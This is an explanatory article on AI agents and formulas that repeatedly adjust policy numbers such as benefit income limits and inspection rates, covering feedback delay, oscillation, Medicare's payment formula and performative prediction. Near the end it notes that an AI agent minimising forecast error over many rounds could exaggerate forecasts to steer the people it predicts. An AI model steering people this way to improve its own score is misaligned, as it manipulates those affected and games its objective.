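# AI agents that continuously adjust policy parameters: stability and human oversight

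## What does it mean for an AI agent to adjust policy parameters, and how common is it?

A policy parameter is a number in a rule, such as a threshold, weight, rate or price, that an institution can change without rewriting the rule. Governments have long adjusted such numbers, typically once a year with the budget or after a formal review. Software can adjust them every month, or every few minutes, in response to measured results. That software may now be an AI agent, which is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal. Engineers have studied self-correcting systems in steam engines, thermostats and aircraft, and much of what they learned about when such systems settle and when they oscillate also applies to public policy. One difference is that the people affected by a policy can read the rule and change their behaviour to suit it.

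One example of a policy parameter is the income limit for a means-tested benefit, above which a household receives nothing. Another is a pupil weight in a school funding formula. A weight of 0.25 for children from poor families gives a school a quarter more money for each such child than for any other. A third is an inspectorate's inspection rate, the share of building sites or restaurants that its staff visit in a year. Each of these numbers can change while the rule stays the same.

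### The feedback loop

Suppose a labour inspectorate visits 10 per cent of building sites a year, and a random sample shows serious safety breaches at 8 per cent of all sites. The minister wants to reduce that to 5 per cent, which becomes the target for the measured result. The controller is whatever decides the next value of the parameter, in this case the inspection rate. It can be a formula, a trained model, an AI agent or an official with a spreadsheet. The controller compares 8 with 5, calculates an error of three percentage points, and raises the inspection rate to 12 per cent.

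The controller then has to wait for building firms to notice the extra visits and repair their scaffolding, and for the next sample to reach the database. Delay is the time between a parameter change and its effect appearing in the controller's data. When the new figure arrives, the controller compares again and repeats the cycle of measuring, comparing, adjusting and waiting, which is called a feedback loop.

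The size of each adjustment also matters. If each extra point of inspection lowers the breach rate by half a point, raising the inspection rate from 10 to 12 per cent removes one point of the three-point error. The correction strength is the share of the observed error that one adjustment would remove if nothing else changed, which here is one third. Going straight to 16 per cent would give a correction strength of one. No real inspectorate knows the half-point figure precisely, so a controller set to correct a third of the error may correct two thirds of it, or hardly any.

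### One number, thousands of cases

Most public argument about automated government concerns decisions about individual cases, such as whether software wrongly refused someone a benefit or flagged a family for investigation. Setting a parameter, by contrast, changes a rule's effect for everyone at once. Each change still leads to decisions about individual cases when somebody applies the rule.

A benefit with an income limit of 2,000 a month might go to 400,000 households, 3 per cent of which have incomes above 1,900. If the controller lowers the limit to 1,900, those 12,000 households lose the benefit without anyone reviewing their cases. In a school system that pays 8,000 per pupil, cutting the extra funding weight for poor children from 0.25 to 0.20 takes 120,000 a year from a school with 300 such children. For an inspectorate responsible for 20,000 sites, raising the share it inspects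 from 10 to 12 per cent means 400 more visits.

An officer who misreads a payslip harms one household, and an appeal can correct the mistake, but a badly chosen income limit harms every household near it in the same way. Appeals won't reveal that mistake, because each refusal is correct under the limit in force. If the limit also changes every month, a household with a steady income of 1,950 can lose the benefit, regain it and lose it again within a year.

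### Four degrees of delegation

At the lowest degree of delegation, a fixed formula or automatic trigger moves the parameter. In American unemployment insurance, benefits last 26 weeks in most states, and a trigger in a programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment rate passes a threshold set in law (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, 2022, *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*). The trigger does not adapt, and anyone with the unemployment figures can work out what it will do next. It is inactive most of the time. In early spring 2026, no state met the conditions, according to the US government's weekly bulletin, *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026).

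In a second arrangement, a fixed formula uses a trained model's score. In Nevada's school funding, a machine-learning score for each pupil helps decide who counts as at risk and so brings a school extra money. Legislators still choose the funding weight for at-risk pupils, but the model influences how many pupils it applies to, so retraining the model or moving its cut-off can shift large sums without changing the weight.

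Further along, a model recommends values and officials decide. The United Arab Emirates gave its Cabinet an AI adviser in September 2026, as Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. This adviser fits the category only where it advises on numbers such as an income limit. *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, describes a clearer example in a hypothetical county. AI would monitor programmes continuously, suggest corrections when they go off track, and recommend moving money between housing vouchers, public transport and air quality, while policymakers would make the final decision.

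Full delegation, the fourth degree, means that an agent sets the parameter values itself. This already happens in some places with parameters that aren't set by statute. Software resets some road and parking prices without a person approving each change, and in 2020 a learning system at the Greek border chose which arriving travellers to test for the coronavirus, in effect setting an inspection rate for each group. For decisions as important as those that legislatures and cabinets usually make themselves, the examples come from simulations.

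*A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations* (Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, trained by reinforcement learning on pandemic data from 186 countries. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial which actions earn a reward. Every seven days the agent picked one of three lockdown levels and one of three travel restriction levels. The reward gave a fall in infections twice the weight of a fall in deaths or a rise in recoveries. Over 100 simulated weeks, the agent accumulated a reward equal to about 12.5 per cent of the population, compared with 9.5 per cent for the policies governments had chosen.

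That gap is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. The agent suspended flights in about 98 per cent of its decisions, and the reward function did not penalise this. Real governments pay for grounded aircraft and closed restaurants, and they also used many measures that the model leaves out, as Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment does show that an agent can adjust national policy settings each week without a person choosing each step. Whether it adjusted them well depends on the reward function, which somebody had to write and which left out most of what ministers argued about in 2020.

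### How far governments have gone

The broadest count covers members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 member countries with data use AI somewhere in government. Thirty-one use it for internal processes and 27 for public services, but only 13 use it to support policymaking, up from 11 of 33 in the survey two years earlier.

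Even those 13 are mostly far from adjusting parameters, if the OECD's chosen example is typical. That example, Parlex, is a British research assistant that searches parliamentary debates and questions to help officials prepare ministers. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, also mostly helps public servants, with 20 of the 36 countries using it to support them in tasks such as drafting and searching. The answers largely describe 2023 and 2024, and neither the United States nor Germany took part, so the figures probably understate use at the end of 2026.

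In the same survey, only 10 of the 36 countries had measured the impact, financial or otherwise, of any use of AI in government, and 11 audit AI systems after deployment. A feedback controller needs reliable measurements of what its last change did. Most of these governments do not yet have such measurements for the AI tools they already run, which are simpler than an agent that adjusts a benefit threshold.

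Ambitions for AI agents have moved faster than their use in practice. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from systems that answer questions to systems that act, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries "rather than directing each step". The group's members, from several governments, agreed that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The World Economic Forum (2026) advised public bodies to start with the functions they are most ready for, run small pilots before scaling up, and keep to "bounded autonomy", meaning deliberate limits on what an agent may do.

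In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates set one of the boldest targets, announcing that agentic AI would transform half of its government sectors, services and processes within two years. By late November, with most of the two years still to run, the country had signed up 17 technology partners, as Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap*.

In December the same government issued a federal decree-law that lets federal bodies use AI to carry out their statutory functions and make decisions, without amending each separate law. AI systems may analyse and recommend under the law but may not exercise discretionary powers, Al Amir reported in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. On a plain reading, software may compute an income limit from a formula set out in law, but if the law leaves the limit to an authority's discretion, a person there must choose it. So although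 the government wants agents in half of its operations, it has reserved this choice for people. Full delegation of statutory parameters, the numbers that a law fixes or empowers a named authority to fix, remains rare.

### The case for adjusting faster

Few governments delegate these numbers. The best argument for doing so is that legislatures and agencies react late, and the delay harms people. Leaving a parameter alone can also change the policy. An income limit of 2,000 left unchanged through three years of 4 per cent inflation is worth about 1,780 at the first year's prices, so it has fallen by a ninth in real terms without anyone voting for the change.

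Delay does more harm in an emergency. Abdollahi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rahmandad and colleagues in which slightly more responsive pandemic policy reduced deaths by 14 per cent, more than vaccinating half the population.

US unemployment benefits illustrate the case for automatic adjustment, and there are decades of records to study. During recessions, Congress has usually extended benefits by passing a special law, so the timing depends on politics. In an article on the study by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, Dizikes (2022) noted that for some workers the money arrives too late to prevent a financial crisis at home. Others have needed payments while Congress was still debating them. A trigger tied to the unemployment rate would extend benefits without waiting for that debate.

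Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated the week-by-week job histories of individual workers, grouped by state, under different benefit rules. In these simulations, the common proposals for automatic triggers cost almost nothing more than what Congress did after the fact. This counts in the triggers' favour, because a government could promise help in advance for roughly what it already spends on improvising.

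In the simulation, triggers would have added about as many weeks of benefits in total as the special extensions in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, but fewer of them where jobs were scarcest. Rules designed to take effect at the start of a recession extended benefits in healthier labour markets than past extensions had, presumably in part because unemployment has not yet risen far at that point, whereas it has by the time Congress acts. These findings concern cost and coverage. They do not put a value on the hardship that earlier payments would prevent, which is the benefit advocates of triggers care about most.

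Critics also dispute the cost. The American Enterprise Institute (2022), a conservative think tank, examined one prominent proposal and concluded that it would have greatly expanded the amount and duration of benefits in the past two recessions, at considerable expense to taxpayers. The two results can both be right, because they cover different proposals and different recessions. A trigger's cost depends on its threshold and how many weeks of benefits it adds, which are also policy parameters that somebody has to set.

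Longer benefits might also discourage people from taking jobs, which would raise unemployment and keep the trigger switched on. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) compared states that had chosen different options under Extended Benefits. It found that extensions had minimal effects when benefits already lasted a long time, as in the Great Recession. Under those conditions, the trigger responds to the unemployment rate but has little effect on it, so the feedback is weak. Feedback is a harder problem when a controller changes an income limit or an inspection rate in order to move the measured result.

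Congress still sets the trigger itself. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a bill introduced in October, has a section on improving the extended benefit triggers. Another Senate bill, S.2312, would, for example, switch on extra benefits when a state's unemployment rate averaged at least 5.5 per cent over the latest three months of published data. Suppose a state's rate jumps from 4 to 7 per cent and stays there. The three-month average is 5 per cent after one month, which is too low, and 6 per cent after two, which is high enough. But statisticians need some weeks to publish the figure, so help would start nearly three months after the jump, even without any political delay.

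## Why do delay and strong corrections make a policy oscillate?

A controller that steers the result it measures keeps making changes before data on its last change arrive, and all of these changes take effect. An unemployment trigger largely avoids this problem.

Take the labour inspectorate again, with 8 per cent of building sites in serious breach, a target of 5 per cent and an inspection rate of 10 per cent. Suppose it now resets the inspection rate every quarter, using breach data that arrive $d$ quarters late. Let $x(t)$ be the error in quarter $t$, meaning the breach rate minus the target, and let $\kappa$ be the correction strength. Each quarter the inspectorate changes the inspection rate by enough to remove the share $\kappa$ of the error in its latest data. If building firms respond within a quarter and always in the same way, and nothing else changes, the next error is

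$$x(t+1) = x(t) - \kappa\,x(t-d)$$

With $d = 0$, the inspectorate knows this quarter's error when it sets next quarter's rate, but with $d = 2$ it acts on figures that are half a year old.

### Two runs of the same inspectorate

Start with data two quarters late and a correction strength of one third. The breach rate has been 8 per cent for some time. From then on, quarter by quarter, it runs:

8, 7, 6, 5, 4.3, 4, 4, 4.2, 4.6, 4.9, 5.1, 5.3, 5.3

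The breach rate reaches the target after three quarters, but the newest figure in the database at that point is the 7 per cent from two quarters earlier, so the inspectorate raises the inspection rate again. It starts to cut inspections in quarter 6, when it first sees a figure below 5 per cent. The breach rate falls one percentage point below the target, then rises a third of a point above it. Each swing is about a third the size of the previous one, so the oscillation dies out.

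Now suppose that firms respond twice as strongly to inspections as the inspectorate believes. Its formula is the same, but each adjustment removes two thirds of the observed error instead of one third:

8, 6, 4, 2, 1.3, 2, 4, 6.4, 8.4, 9.1, 8.1, 5.9, 3.1, 1.0, 0.4

In quarter 9 the breach rate is 9.1 per cent, which is higher than before the inspectorate acted. The low points are wasteful too. In quarter 4 the inspectorate visits 16.7 per cent of sites, when 13 per cent would hold the target. For an inspectorate with 20,000 sites, the difference is about 730 visits a year.

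These swings grow until, within six years, the equation gives a breach rate below zero, which is impossible. A real inspectorate would hit some limit first and swing back from there. The two runs differ only in how strongly firms respond.

### How strong a correction can be

To find the boundary between the two cases, suppose the error multiplies by the same number $\lambda$ every quarter. Putting $x(t) = \lambda^t$ into the equation gives

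$$\lambda^{d+1} - \lambda^d + \kappa = 0$$

The error dies out only if every solution $\lambda$ is smaller than one in size, including the complex solutions, which represent oscillations. The exact condition, which Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis, is

$$0 < \kappa < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}$$

Overshooting starts at a much lower strength. For the error to shrink without changing sign, the equation needs a solution $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which means that $\kappa = \lambda^d(1-\lambda)$. The right-hand side is largest when $\lambda = d/(d+1)$, and its value there is

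$$\frac{d^d}{(d+1)^{d+1}}$$

Any stronger correction makes the error cross zero repeatedly, even if the swings eventually fade. Shen and Stavroulakis (2001) use the same threshold in *Oscillation criteria for delay difference equations* for corrections whose strength varies over time.

| Data late by | Overshoots above a strength of | Swings stop dying out at a strength of | Full cycle at that limit |
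|---|---|---|---|
| 0 quarters | 1 | 2 | 2 quarters |
| 1 quarter | 0.25 | 1 | 6 quarters |
| 2 quarters | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 quarters |
| 4 quarters | 0.082 | 0.347 | 18 quarters |

With up-to-date data, an inspectorate can correct the whole error in one step and reach the target. If the data are one quarter late, the same correction produces breach rates of 8, 5, 2, 2, 5, 8 and 8 per cent, and the cycle then repeats forever. If the data are a year late, correcting one third of the error each time, which worked in the first run, is barely below the stability limit.

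Weak corrections also have a drawback, because they can leave a problem such as unsafe scaffolding partly uncorrected for years. With data a year late and a correction strength of 0.08, just low enough to avoid overshooting, the error takes seven quarters to fall below half its original size. After three years, about a fifth of it remains.

The length of the cycle also makes the problem hard to recognise. At the stability limit, with data a year late, a full cycle takes four and a half years. A minister in office for two years would see the breach rate mostly rise or mostly fall, and could mistake half a cycle for the success or failure of a policy.

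Adjusting more often only slightly increases the total correction a controller can make per quarter without causing instability. Suppose an AI agent resets the inspection rate every month, but the data are still a year late. Then $d$ is 12 and the stability limit falls to about 0.126 per adjustment. Three monthly corrections at that limit add up to 0.377, slightly more than the 0.347 allowed for a single quarterly correction. If the agent applied the old correction strength of one third every month, the system would become unstable.

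### The product of strength and delay

When adjustments are continuous, a single number determines stability. Let $b$ be the response strength, the share of the observed error that the controller removes per unit of time, and let $\Delta$ be the delay. The error dies out if

$$b\,\Delta < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

At the stability boundary, the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle. The correction is strongest just as the error reaches zero, so it pushes the error past zero. The quarterly table follows nearly the same rule. Multiplying each stability limit by $d + \tfrac12$, where $d$ is the number of quarters the data is late, gives 1.5, 1.55 and 1.56 for data one, two and four quarters late. The extra half accounts for each setting staying in force for a whole quarter. Anything that lengthens the delay, including a wait for human approval, lowers the maximum safe correction strength.

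Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, applies this condition to a population in which people choose whether to break a rule. Breaking it brings a net benefit $a$, and punishment costs $C$. The authority punishes with a probability $p$ that rises with the share of rule-breakers, $x$, but it sees that share only after a delay:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left[a - C\,p\big(x(t-\Delta)\big)\right]$$

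Rule-breaking spreads while the benefit exceeds the expected punishment and shrinks when it doesn't. The factor $x(1-x)$ makes the change fastest when the population is evenly split. The benefit equals the expected punishment at the share $x^*$ where $p(x^*) = a/C$. Without delay, this equilibrium is always stable.

The punishment probability follows an S-shaped curve. Its sharpness $k$ sets how abruptly the authority switches from tolerance to enforcement as rule-breaking passes a threshold. The critical delay, beyond which the balance becomes unstable, is

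$$\Delta_c = \frac{\pi}{2\,k\,a\,x^*(1-x^*)\left(1-\frac{a}{C}\right)}$$

Suppose the benefit is 0.5, the penalty is 1, and the balance lies at 30 per cent rule-breakers. With a sharpness of 20, the denominator is 2 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 2.1, so the critical delay is about 1.5 time units. With a sharpness of 5, the authority reacts a quarter as sharply and can tolerate four times the delay, about 6 time units. Near the balance, each extra percentage point of rule-breaking raises the probability of punishment by 5 percentage points at a sharpness of 20, and by 1.25 at a sharpness of 5.

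Itkin also proved that the oscillations in this model stay bounded. Just past the critical delay, the share of rule-breakers starts to oscillate with a small amplitude, which grows as the delay increases. The inspectorate's equation was linear, so nothing in it limited the size of the oscillations. In Itkin's model, they are limited by the S-shaped curve and by the requirement that the share of rule-breakers stay between 0 and 100 per cent.

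### A simulation with 240 agents

The formula assumes a uniform population that mixes freely. Itkin tested whether the instability persists in a less idealised population, a simulated network of 240 agents in six communities. Here the agents represent the people or firms subject to the rule, and a separate authority is the controller. At each of 500 steps, every agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Radical behaviour brings the largest reward, but also the largest loss if the authority punishes it. The authority averages the behaviour it can see into an alarm signal, and sets the probability of punishment based on the signal's value several steps earlier.

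Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents choose at random with constant probabilities and ignore the authority. Reactive agents follow a threshold rule with no memory, so they escalate as soon as the alarm is low. Learning agents keep a running estimate of how well each action has worked in each situation, taking into account the punishments they have received.

A run counted as runaway if radical agents exceeded 40 per cent of the population at any time in its second half. "Runaway" is a strong term for this, because even in those runs radicals averaged no more than 30 per cent of the population over that half. The table gives the percentage of runaway runs out of 50 for each combination.

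| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The clearest evidence comes from the reactive agents, whose runs were all stable without delay. In a finer set of runs, 90 per cent were still stable at a delay of two steps, but 62 per cent ran away at three. Fixed agents never ran away, because they don't respond to the authority, so there is no feedback loop to destabilise.

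With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, sharper enforcement also increased the share of runaway runs, from 16 per cent at a sharpness of 3 to 64 per cent at a sharpness of 40.

Itkin concludes that memoryless reaction to old signals causes the instability, and that learning partly protects against it. The comparison supports the first claim better than the second. Learning agents ran away less often than reactive ones at every delay of four steps or more. But with no delay, only about 42 per cent of the learning agents' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs, so learning also introduced some instability.

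In the last experiment, the authority itself learned, which is the closest this study comes to an AI agent adjusting a policy parameter. It chose among six levels of enforcement and was rewarded for having fewer radicals and using less enforcement. Its information was again delayed, here by six steps. Against learning agents, runaway runs fell from 32 to 20 per cent, while runs with smaller oscillations rose from 32 to 40 per cent. Stable runs rose only from 36 to 40 per cent. So the learning authority seems to have turned some runaway runs into milder cycles without restoring stability. With 50 runs per version, the difference in runaway runs could be chance, and Itkin calls the result exploratory.

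This stylised model is the work of one independent researcher, Itkin, who did not fit it to any real institution and chose high values of sharpness so that instability would appear at the delays tested. The percentages also depend on the threshold for counting a run as runaway. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, raising that threshold from 30 to 50 per cent radicals lowers the share of runaway runs from 100 to 64 per cent. The ranking of the three kinds of agent held across that range and on a denser network. Delay doesn't destabilise every system. Itkin cites a 2012 study by Iijima in which a class of delayed models stayed stable however long the delay. The simulation is useful evidence that the mechanism can persist despite noise, networks and learning, but it doesn't establish how much delay is too much for an inspectorate.

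### Phillips, Friedman and the timing of economic policy

Economists ran into the same problem when governments began using spending, taxes and interest rates to smooth out booms and recessions. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) traces the use of classic control theory in economic policy to 1954 work by Bill Phillips, the engineer turned economist after whom the Phillips curve is named. Phillips modeled governments that respond to the current gap between actual and desired output, to the accumulated gap, or to how fast the gap is changing. When he added realistic lags, policies that looked sensible could themselves cause cycles.

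Markets can oscillate without any government intervention, so leaving a policy parameter alone doesn't guarantee stability. In the cobweb model that Mordecai Ezekiel described in 1938, farmers decide how much to produce based on last season's price. A high price leads to a large harvest, which pushes the price down, which leads to a small harvest. Chatelain and Ralf show that prices settle only if each season's surplus or shortage is smaller than the one before. If farmers respond too strongly, the swings persist or grow.

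Milton Friedman approached the question through statistics in 1953. His argument doesn't need a model of the loop. Treat the economy as the sum of a disturbance, meaning the ups and downs that would happen anyway, and the effect of policy. If their standard deviations are $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_p$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance of the sum is

$$\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_p^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_p$$

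Policy helps only if this is smaller than $\sigma_d^2$, the variance without any policy. That requires

$$\rho < -\frac{\sigma_p}{2\sigma_d}$$

A negative correlation means that policy pushes against the disturbance on average, but that isn't enough to meet the condition. If policy is as large as the disturbance, the correlation has to be below −0.5 for the variance to fall. At −0.4, a policy of that size raises the variance by 20 per cent, even though it pushes the right way more often than not. A policy half that size reduces the variance by 15 per cent. The best size at that correlation is 40 per cent of the disturbance, which reduces the variance by only 16 per cent.

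Delay weakens the correlation. If an economy rises and falls in a smooth five-year cycle, and a policy copies that cycle in reverse at full size with no delay, the correlation between the two is −1. A delay of ten months, a sixth of the cycle, weakens it to −0.5. If the delay is longer than that, the country would be better off without the policy.

A ten-month delay is not long in practice. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) summarises Friedman's view that monetary policy has an "inside lag" before the authority responds and an "outside lag" before its response affects the economy, and that both are long and variable. In the non-wartime American business cycles that Friedman and Schwartz studied, growth in the money supply peaked an average of 16 months before the economy did. Variable lags are harder to deal with than long but predictable ones, because a controller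 can allow for a delay of known length.

Friedman concluded that the central bank should let the money supply grow at a fixed rate instead of reacting to events. This doesn't follow from the algebra, since a weaker response can also meet his condition. The evidence for the fixed rule is mixed, even in Bordo and Schwartz's sympathetic account. In simulations, it did better than actual policy for the years between the world wars, but most studies found that actual policy did better from the Second World War to the mid-1960s.

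Chatelain and Ralf argue that leading economists in the 1970s and 1980s exaggerated the case against policies that respond to events, going further than the mathematics justified, and that this delayed the use of newer control methods built for uncertain systems. Responsive policy regained its standing after 1993 with the Taylor rule, a formula that ties the interest rate to inflation and output. Friedman's condition is still a useful test for an AI agent that adjusts a parameter. To meet it, the agent's designers have to show that its corrections arrive while the problem still exists and are small enough given how well they are timed.

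### How Medicare accumulated its errors

The inspectorate's controller responds only to the error in its latest data. Some controllers also respond to the running total of past errors, which engineers call integral control. The total keeps growing as long as any error remains, so the controller eventually removes even a small persistent error, but it also tends to overshoot. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* gives the example of a car set to 60 that slows down uphill, then does 80 downhill to bring its average back up.

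The oscillation is worse when something stops the controller from acting while its total of past errors keeps growing, which engineers call integrator windup. When the obstacle disappears, the controller corrects for the whole total, even if the current error is small.

A clear example is the Sustainable Growth Rate formula for doctors' fees in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Congress created it in 1997 because Medicare controlled the fee for each service but not the number of services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, officials compared total spending on doctors' services since April 1996 with a cumulative target every year. The target grew with the economy and the number of patients, among other things. If spending was below the target, fees rose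 faster than doctors' costs. If it was above, the formula cut future fees to recover the excess.

The cumulative target made overshooting part of the design. A programme that overspends for three years only has to return to an annual target in the fourth, but under a cumulative target it has to spend less than the yearly amount until it has offset the excess from all three years.

At first a booming economy raised the target quickly, and fees went up by 5.5 per cent in 2000 and 5.0 per cent in 2001, more than twice the rise in doctors' costs. Then economic growth slowed while spending on doctors accelerated, and the formula cut fees by 4.8 per cent in 2002. Congress allowed that cut but blocked every later one. Between 2003 and April 2014 it passed 17 laws to override the formula, some lasting only a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR)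 and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015).

One of these laws, passed in 2003, made the target less volatile by tying it to a ten-year average of economic growth, but Congress did not raise the target to make up for the cuts it blocked. Fees stayed level or rose slightly, spending stayed above what the formula allowed, and the accumulated excess grew. The formula had a step cap, a limit on how far a parameter may move in one adjustment. The cap held the correction for overspending to 7 per cent a year, which made the excess grow faster. Even so, the scheduled fee cut rose from 4.4 per cent for 2003 to 10.1 per cent for early 2008, 21.3 per cent for 2010 and 27.4 per cent for 2012.

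Cuts that large were possible because, from the end of 2006, each override law required officials to calculate fees after it expired as if the override had never happened. The cap limited each year's correction but not the combined effect of postponed ones. For example, if the formula calls for a 5 per cent cut in each of four years and Congress postpones all of them, fees fall by 18.5 per cent in one step when the last override expires.

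The scheduled cut then shrank to 26.5 per cent for 2013 and 20.1 per cent for 2014. Spending on doctors had been growing more slowly and had been below the formula's targets for three years, so the excess began to fall.

This also made the formula cheaper to abolish. Official budget estimators have to assume that current law will take effect, so they counted the scheduled cuts as savings and any repeal as new spending. The official estimate of the cost of freezing fees for ten years instead fell from 273 billion dollars in July 2012 to 138 billion by February 2013. President Obama signed the law that repealed the formula on 16 April 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)* (2015). The repeal came just in time to avert a 21 per cent cut, *Psychiatric News* reported in *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan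 Agreement* (2015).

Nobody knows whether fees would have oscillated if Congress had let the formula run. It might have brought spending back to the target over a decade or so, with steep fee cuts on the way. It might also have driven doctors out of the programme. The cuts applied to all doctors equally, so no doctor could avoid one by ordering fewer tests. The record does show that overriding a controller's output doesn't stop it from accumulating errors.

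Engineers prevent windup by freezing the running total of error whenever the controller can't act. Congress could have done much the same by raising the cumulative target each time it blocked a cut. An AI agent that tracks accumulated error needs a similar provision for human overrides. If an official holds an income limit fixed for a year and the agent keeps adding to its running total, it may try to make a year's worth of corrections on the day it regains control.

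## What happens when people respond to the changing rule?

The building firms in the inspectorate example always reacted to inspections in the same way, but real firms and households learn a rule and plan around it. When the rule changes, their behaviour changes too, which alters the data the controller uses for its next adjustment.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formulates this problem mathematically. In one of its examples, a bank that estimates a loan applicant has a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is a performative effect, a change that a prediction or rule causes in the behaviour it describes.

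Institutions usually deal with shifting data by refitting, which means recalculating the rule from the latest figures. Let $\theta_t$ be the rule in force in round $t$, and $D(\theta_t)$ the data that people produce under it. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the rule $\theta$ fits a data point $z$. Refitting picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

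People then react to the new rule, which changes the data used in the next refit. A stable point is a rule that refitting leaves unchanged, while an optimal point is a rule with the lowest loss after people have responded to it.

### An income limit that follows its own data

A council has a fixed budget for a heating allowance. Each year it works out from the latest applications which income limit the budget can support, and adopts that limit. A higher limit brings publicity, so more people at every income apply, and the limit that the budget can support falls. In hundreds a month, the rule is

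$$\text{next limit} = 10 + a \times \text{current limit}$$

With $a = -0.5$ and no allowance at the start, the limit runs 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and approaches 6.67. This is the stable point, because 667 applications a month support exactly that limit.

With $a = -1.2$, there is still a stable point at about 455 a month, but refitting moves away from it. A council that starts close by, at 400, gets limits of 400, 520, 380, 550, 340, 590 and 290. Each limit is a fifth further from the stable point than the last, and on the opposite side. The correction strength in the delay equation has risen from 1.5 to 2.2, which exceeds the stability threshold of 2 for up-to-date data. If the council moved only halfway to the refitted limit each year, the limit would go from 400 to 460, 454 and 455, then settle.

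Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can move when the rule changes by one unit. This movement is the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one dataset into the other. The curvature $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from its best value. The smoothness $\beta$ is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the rule shifts by one unit. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

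If the council's loss is the squared gap between the limit it sets and the limit its budget supports, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the absolute value of $a$. When the condition fails, refitting is no longer guaranteed to converge, though it still can in some problems.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that kept retraining a credit-scoring model. The borrowers' records were real, but a formula generated their responses, such as changing how many credit lines they had open. Retraining settled within a few rounds when such changes were hard for borrowers to make and diverged when they were easy. A real institution doesn't know $\varepsilon$ in advance and can learn it only by changing the rule and watching what people do.

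### Stable and optimal rules can differ

In another example from the same paper, a feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and an event happens with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The forecast is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The number $\mu$ is the real difference between the two groups, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's influence on the event. With squared error as the loss, the two solutions are

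$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable rule forecasts 75 per cent for the group with $X = +1$, and the event happens 75 per cent of the time. The optimal rule forecasts 83 per cent, but the event happens only 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast pushes the event closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict. An analyst who refitted the optimal rule to the data it produced would correct the exaggeration and move back towards the stable rule.

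*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) describes the same incentive in forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes. When outcomes follow the forecast, the forecast with the lowest error is more extreme than the true probability. If the forecaster updates faster than people can adapt, exaggerating doesn't reduce error in a single round, because people are still reacting to the previous forecast. Over two rounds it does, because a worse first forecast makes the second outcome more predictable. An AI agent that minimises forecasting error over many rounds could therefore end up steering the people whose behaviour it forecasts.

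### When no single rule is stable

The convergence condition assumes that a small change in the rule has a small effect on the data. All-or-nothing responses can break that assumption. For example, a school might give a pupil extra teaching if the predicted chance of graduating is one half or less. If the pupil always graduates with the extra teaching and never without it, refitting to the latest result gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, because any forecast leads to a result that contradicts it.

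*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that no-regret algorithms can avoid this problem. These are learning methods whose average loss, over enough rounds, is no worse than that of the best single rule chosen in hindsight on the same data. For squared error, one such method refits to the whole history instead of only the latest round. At the school, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.57, which approach one half.

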